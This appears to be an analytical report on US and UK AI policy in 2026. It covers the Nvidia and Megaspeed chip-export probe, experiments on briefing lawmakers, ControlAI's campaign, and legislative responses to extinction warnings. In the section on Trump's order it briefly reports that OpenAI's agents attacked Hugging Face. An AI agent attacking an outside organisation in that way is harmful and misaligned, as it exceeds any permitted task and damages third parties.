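One possible reason is doubt about the evidence. Singapore's police found no offence, though they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American officials disagreed about whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Megaspeed says it has broken no laws.

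But the government can blacklist a company without proof of a crime or of spying. When BIS listed Megaspeed, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Commerce had been suspicious enough to send agents to Singapore 17 months earlier. It can't have been worried about revealing the investigation, because those agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

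Diplomacy explains the delay better than a wish to protect Nvidia. Before Megaspeed, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and the Chinese memory maker CXMT. If Lutnick had wanted only to protect Nvidia, he would have had little reason to spare CXMT. A general reluctance to upset Beijing during a trade truce fits all three cases and his reported warning about a trade war.

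Bessent's account also leaves unclear whether any department called for a vote on putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. Under its published procedures, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury decides by majority vote who goes on the list. If State, Defense and Treasury all wanted Megaspeed listed, they should have had three of the five votes. Commerce could still have delayed the listing, because it chairs the committee and issues the rule.

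Trump may also have changed his mind. One of the officials who spoke to Axios said Lutnick had previously met the President privately and talked him out of a limit on exports. Trump has said he found both sides of the Megaspeed argument acceptable. If he agreed with Bessent in one meeting and with Lutnick in the next, his orders were not necessarily ignored.

Senior officials did not describe Trump's policy consistently. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes him as saying "above A100s". But Trump had personally approved sales of the H200, which beats the A100 on every important measure and the H100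 on memory. Bessent may have misspoken on live television, but if he didn't, he had misunderstood the most important chip decision of the previous year.

### What changed in November

The administration moved quickly once the story was public. It announced the remote-access rule on 16 November and listed Megaspeed and six linked companies on 23 November, 18 days after Trump's reported order and about six months after the classified memo. Officials announced no new discovery about Megaspeed in between, but newspapers had begun writing about it every day. Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

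Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November, the day after Trump publicly asked it to, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump said the board had wanted to know whether there was a national security problem and that, "after a lot of research", his administration had told it there was not. He also said the Attorney General had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO*.

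That assurance was stronger than the facts allowed. The Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed, and the FBI was still investigating Alice Huang, so a lack of evidence at that point did not clear them. A person can also create a security risk without breaking any law. Jensen Huang denies giving her sensitive information. According to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he also says the government never gave him a defensive briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. If he is right, the warning reached the President but not Jensen Huang, who could most easily have acted on it.

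### What Congress is trying to find out

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed and had never knowingly diverted chips. Senators reminded him that he had said in a November 2025 interview that the company had found "no diversion". According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" and could not recall when he heard about Nvidia's own ban.

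By his own account, Huang knew the government was investigating one of his big customers when he was urging Trump to approve the H200. It isn't clear whether he told Trump, but Trump did not depend on him for that information, because the investigators worked for Lutnick.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked what Huang had done and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Only officials can answer the second question. Lutnick agreed to testify, withdrew, then agreed again after Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, threatened to compel him, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. Scott also wants Kessler to appear. Senators plan to ask how the department assessed the Chinese buyers before it approved the H200 licences and what safeguards it attached.

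House committees have questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in private, and members said that Teter contradicted Huang. Wyden and Neal are investigating the H200 decision, and other Democrats are looking at Nvidia's influence over the Megaspeed inquiry. RedState, citing the New York Times, reported that Teter contacted Commerce's investigators in August 2025 after they had declined to meet him, and that the Justice Department later asked the investigators to pause. A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

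Documents written before November 2026 would be the most useful evidence, because nobody involved needed to make excuses yet. CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* reports that Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to keep its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. Those records may show whether anyone gave Trump a written argument against selling the H200, and what Commerce officials did in the days after each of his reported approvals.

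### Ignorance, one-sided advice or inaction

Lack of knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the H20 reversal than for any later decision, but even then it was probably Trump himself who didn't understand the risk. His government had the specialists' letter, and BIS had warned three months earlier that the chip could end up in a supercomputer. Alternatively, Trump may have understood all this and decided that the rare earths mattered more.

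One-sided advice best explains the H200 approval. Trump heard the argument about dependence many times from the man who would profit from it, and the Commerce Secretary, who should have tested it, talked to that same man more than to anyone else. The argument could still be right, but its main claim was about Huawei's future output, and there is no sign that anyone gave Trump an independent estimate of that.

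The licences are harder to classify. BIS cut the companies' requests by about three-quarters, so someone was weighing the risks, and the officials who approved sales to Tencent and Alibaba almost certainly knew about the Pentagon's suspicions. They were applying a policy Trump had chosen, and most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the money and goodwill were worth the risks.

If Axios's sources are right about the memo, a lack of information cannot explain what happened with Megaspeed after May 2026. Commerce had been suspicious for two years, four other agencies wanted to act, and the President had at least received the warning. His officials most likely failed to carry out a decision he had approved. But if the records show that Trump withdrew his approval after talking to Lutnick, then Lutnick was following the President's latest instructions and Trump was responsible for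 the delay.

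## Whether better information changes AI policy

Trump reportedly received a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026, but his officials did not blacklist the company until late November. One case can't show how much information usually matters, because nobody knows what Trump would have done without the warning. Researchers address this problem by briefing randomly chosen politicians and comparing them with politicians they did not brief.

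### Experiments on politicians

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the experiment closest to this subject. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well.

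Those percentages probably make the effect sound bigger than it was. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 legislators responded to the background email. Then about 64 would have responded to expert information and 67 to a story. A legislator who clicks may also learn nothing, or learn something and vote as before. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators are likely to have had a settled view of AI. Schiff and Schiff also found that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, which is discouraging because those with less presumably need more help.

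The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring real decisions. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center think tank, he explains that he briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave each member four, chosen at random, so he could compare bills a member had been briefed on with bills the same member had not. The Niskanen Center presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But Zelizer was working for a caucus inside the legislature, and members may have trusted him more than they would trust a campaigner or a company.

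The best evidence that information can change a policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their study, all at a convention, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor described trials in which such letters had persuaded more people to pay. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns. About 32 per cent of the uninvited mayors' towns used reminders, and a mayor's attendance raised the chance by 10.3 percentage points.

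The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so inviting 100 mayors led about four more towns to adopt the letters, which is still a worthwhile effect for a short talk. Tax officials in those towns also gave more accurate estimates of what the letters achieve, so the mayors evidently passed the information on. The researchers can't rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked just as well.

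In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues let 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, bid for the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study and moved their beliefs towards its findings, though about a quarter did not change their minds.

Politicians can also accept evidence but misjudge how strong it is. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid workers and researchers. The policymakers expected more from the programmes in the study than the researchers did and were more confident in their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Each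 respondent then saw hypothetical new results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none.

A perfect reasoner would revise an estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the old belief, which measures its uncertainty, and V₂ is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 points and a study finds 6. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's variance is three times the official's, k is 0.25 and the new estimate should be 3. Vivalt and Coville's respondents gave too little weight to differences in precision between studies, and they changed their estimates more for good news than for bad. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these habits could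 lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a perfect reasoner would, with a range of likely effects 31 per cent too narrow.

If ministers have the same habits, the words "highly uncertain" in AISI's letter may have influenced them less than they should have. People in the experiment paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval, so AISI might do better to tell a minister that a result comes from ten attempts than to give a margin of error.

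### How far the results apply to AI

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial. The mayors already wanted more tax revenue, had the power to act and could rely on several trials. Frontier AI policy has almost none of these advantages. No trial has shown what a licensing system for developers would do, and an American bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the President's signature. A senator who learns that a model can break into a company network still has to decide what to do about it, whereas mayors who learned that the letters worked had a good reason to send them.

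Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the AI measures most like reminder letters, because they cost little and appeal to people with different expectations of AI. A good briefing could plausibly persuade legislators to vote for them. It would probably have less effect on decisions about chip sales, because the President may value revenue or Beijing's goodwill more than his critics do.

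People's politics can also affect how they read evidence. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the Brazilian officials favoured results that matched their expectations of a programme, but did not test for political bias. Researchers who tested World Bank and British aid staff found that ideology affected how the staff interpreted data, although discussing the data with colleagues seemed to help. Political bias is probably becoming more of a problem for AI policy. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to learn how a seemingly bipartisan issue might become partisan. A briefing is likely to have more influence before a member's party has taken a position, and by 2026 the parties in Congress were already moving apart on AI.

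### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has an obvious reason to describe its briefings as successful, but its figures are detailed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 93 lawmakers at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The paper's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest.

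If each of the campaign's 160 or so meetings was with one such politician, the briefings produced about 78 of the 125 signatures, and the rest came by email or in other ways. The rate also can't be applied to Parliament as a whole, because politicians who agree to meet a campaigner about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation.

García Martínez, who led many of the meetings, writes in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that the first MPs and staff to see the statement told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers then signed it, so she now wants to hear an objection from many more people before she changes a message she cares about. She also advises campaigners to say the same thing to every party, and to suggest early in the meeting something the politician can do. The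 parliamentarian who had asked her what to do complained of going home "very aware" and no better able to act. The Brazilian mayors had an advantage here, because the instructor showed them a sample letter.

ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, while companies concentrate on ministers. Official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job, and counting them doesn't measure whom ministers believed. But the count suggests that a hundred well-briefed backbenchers may have little effect on what the government hears.

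Some of ControlAI's supporters have acted on their concern by proposing laws. The cross-party amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the Secretary of State order a data centre or AI system to be shut down in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted it with ControlAI's help, has also introduced a bill that ControlAI wrote to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that a bill from an individual MP very rarely becomes law, because Parliament gives such bills so little time.

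### Trump's order and the companies' accord

The American and British governments learned of much the same events in 2026. Both knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and both heard in September that Anthropic's researchers were warning of extinction. Each also had its own laboratory testing new models.

Trump had already changed course once. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI, which placed requirements on developers. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, brought back government review of new models on a voluntary basis. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this "a full circle, completed in 17 months". The order also created a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information and directed federal agencies to strengthen their own defences. According to Washington Technology's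 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), certain operators of critical infrastructure were to get early access to new models along with the government. This would give a power company, for example, some time to prepare.

On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of that order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everybody else (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed a version that Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes as friendlier to business, with 30 days of early access instead of 90. Officials can't have learned much about AI models in 12 days, so new information is a poor explanation for the shorter period. It better explains why Trump issued an order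 at all, because models had become far better at hacking in the 17 months since he revoked Biden's order.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, according to Fortune (2026), but the framework that sets out how the reviews work is confidential. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, members of Congress who want to know whether voluntary review is enough will find it hard to judge what the companies have agreed to.

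Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that later that month Trump dismissed the new warnings about AI as a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He had a point about existing powers, since his administration had made Anthropic suspend two models in June without any new law. But he rejects rules that would set out in advance what he or the companies must do.

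On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. He announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. The accord is voluntary, so a company could violate it by dismissing a critical auditor without breaking the law. It could still be useful if the auditors are competent and the government sees their findings. If they report only to the company's board, the accord will do little to inform the government.

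### Burnham's guardrails and Britain's missing law

On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement and proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street sets out. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for members to discuss.

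Burnham hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, near the end of Britain's year as G20 president. The United States is a member, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026). Burnham will therefore have to change Trump's mind, weaken the text until Trump can accept it, or settle for a compact without the country that has most of the leading developers. He will also have to wait a year, and at the rate AISI measured in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time.

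At home, the government's main bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, focuses on the victims of attacks. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has also promised an amendment that commits it to review whether its own services should follow the same rules, but only after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

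As Downing Street describes it, the bill would not require developers to give AISI their models or to delay dangerous releases. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that ministers had promised only that stronger protections would be "considered", changes to the bill "explored" and the reporting of near misses "looked at", according to ITPro. She found no new regulatory powers and no timetable.

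Her criticism is fair, and Burnham's November speech only partly answers it. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but AISI's voluntary agreements already provide much the same. A frontier developer's main testing commitments to the national government are still voluntary in both Britain and the United States, even though the two governments sound very different.

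### Why the two governments differ

Access to information explains little of the difference. The US has the NSA, most of the leading developers and legal powers over them, so its government could know at least as much as the British government. How the information arrived may matter more. Burnham got a letter from his own testing institute, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had an acting director and orders to stop publishing. Trump may also have heard the warnings and distrusted the people giving them, in which case another briefing from the same people would not have helped.

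Ideology is a better explanation of what the two leaders said, but it doesn't explain some of what their governments have done. Trump opposed binding rules on AI long before September, and Labour had promised them in its manifesto. Yet Britain still doesn't have the law Labour promised, and the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend its models despite opposing regulation.

Strict limits on frontier models would fall mostly on American companies, so Burnham can ask for them at less cost to the British economy. But British ministers want those companies to invest in data centres and research in the UK, which may be one reason they ask for limits rather than legislate.

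The difference in national power supports the same conclusion. Trump can cut off access to a model in days by himself, while Burnham needs other governments to agree before he can do anything comparable. A leader in Burnham's position therefore has more reason to want an agreement, whatever he believes about the danger. Trump also sees AI as a contest with China that the US is winning, and a leader with that view will see any shared limit as a disadvantage.

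Timing makes the contrast look larger than it was. Trump wrote his "hoax" posts in mid-September, seven weeks before an election. Burnham spoke at the end of November, after METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, the attack on a British department and AISI's letter. In September, he had not announced a compact or a Cabinet committee. These dates don't show what he would have said in September if he had already had the letter.

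### Congress after the September warnings

Members of Congress make a better comparison, because they work in the same country and heard the same warnings in the same week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session.

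House Speaker Mike Johnson said the fears were overstated and that companies could "self-police". He warned that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. In the Senate, John Barrasso, the second most senior Republican, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

Party explains much, but not all, of this split. Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted a formal testing programme. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject when the committee could do it for them. That division of work is defensible, but the Democrat had already rejected Coxon's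 warning without such a committee's help.

Members mostly promoted bills that were already drafted. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the largest new proposal on 23 and 24 September.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years |
| Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
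| Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Bernie Sanders (I) and Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI until a new department has staff and safety rules, and ban superintelligence |

The Sanders and Casar bill would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, The Standard reports. The head of the new department would adjust that number every year, which partly answers Dickinson and Frazier's objection that ordinary models soon outgrow such thresholds. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill went to committees. The Obernolte and Trahan bill had other difficulties. It would override state laws, which put off some Democrats and safety groups, and the House had only a few working days left before the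 election.

In November the Democrats won both chambers. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans. He expects the new Congress to look for ways around Trump's veto, for example by putting money for CAISI into a spending bill that the President cannot easily reject. Senators could also question nominees about AI and block those whose views they dislike. Members could do all this without knowing more than they did in September, although Wiblin doubts it will be enough without another shock.

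A real rise in concern can therefore leave the law unchanged for some time. British climate campaigners had more in their favour than ControlAI does. When Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign in 2005, most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and 412 MPs eventually signed a motion in support. The Climate Change Act still took three and a half years to pass. By the start of December 2026, less than three months had passed since Coxon's warning.

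### What the comparison can and cannot show

The events of autumn 2026 show that a serious warning is not always enough to make leaders pass binding rules immediately. Coxon's post and the attack on Hugging Face still clearly changed what many members said, and Burnham took much of his argument from AISI's letter. There are at least five plausible explanations for how the two governments responded, and comparing only two governments can't show how much each factor contributed.

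The new Congress will provide a slightly better test. If the House passes a bill in spring that its predecessor ignored in September, and nothing shocking has happened in between, the election will be the most likely reason. If there is another incident first, it will be hard to tell whether the incident or the election led to the bill's passage.

Researchers could learn more by copying Zelizer's method. They could prepare neutral briefings on 12 AI bills, give each of 200 willing congressional offices four of them, chosen at random, and check which bills each member later sponsors or votes for. They could then compare 800 cases in which an office was briefed on a bill with 1,600 in which it was not. Offices that volunteer would probably be more interested in AI than the others, and members might discuss the briefings with colleagues, which would make the briefings' effect harder to measure.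 The experiment also couldn't include the President, because it relies on comparing many officeholders in the same role.
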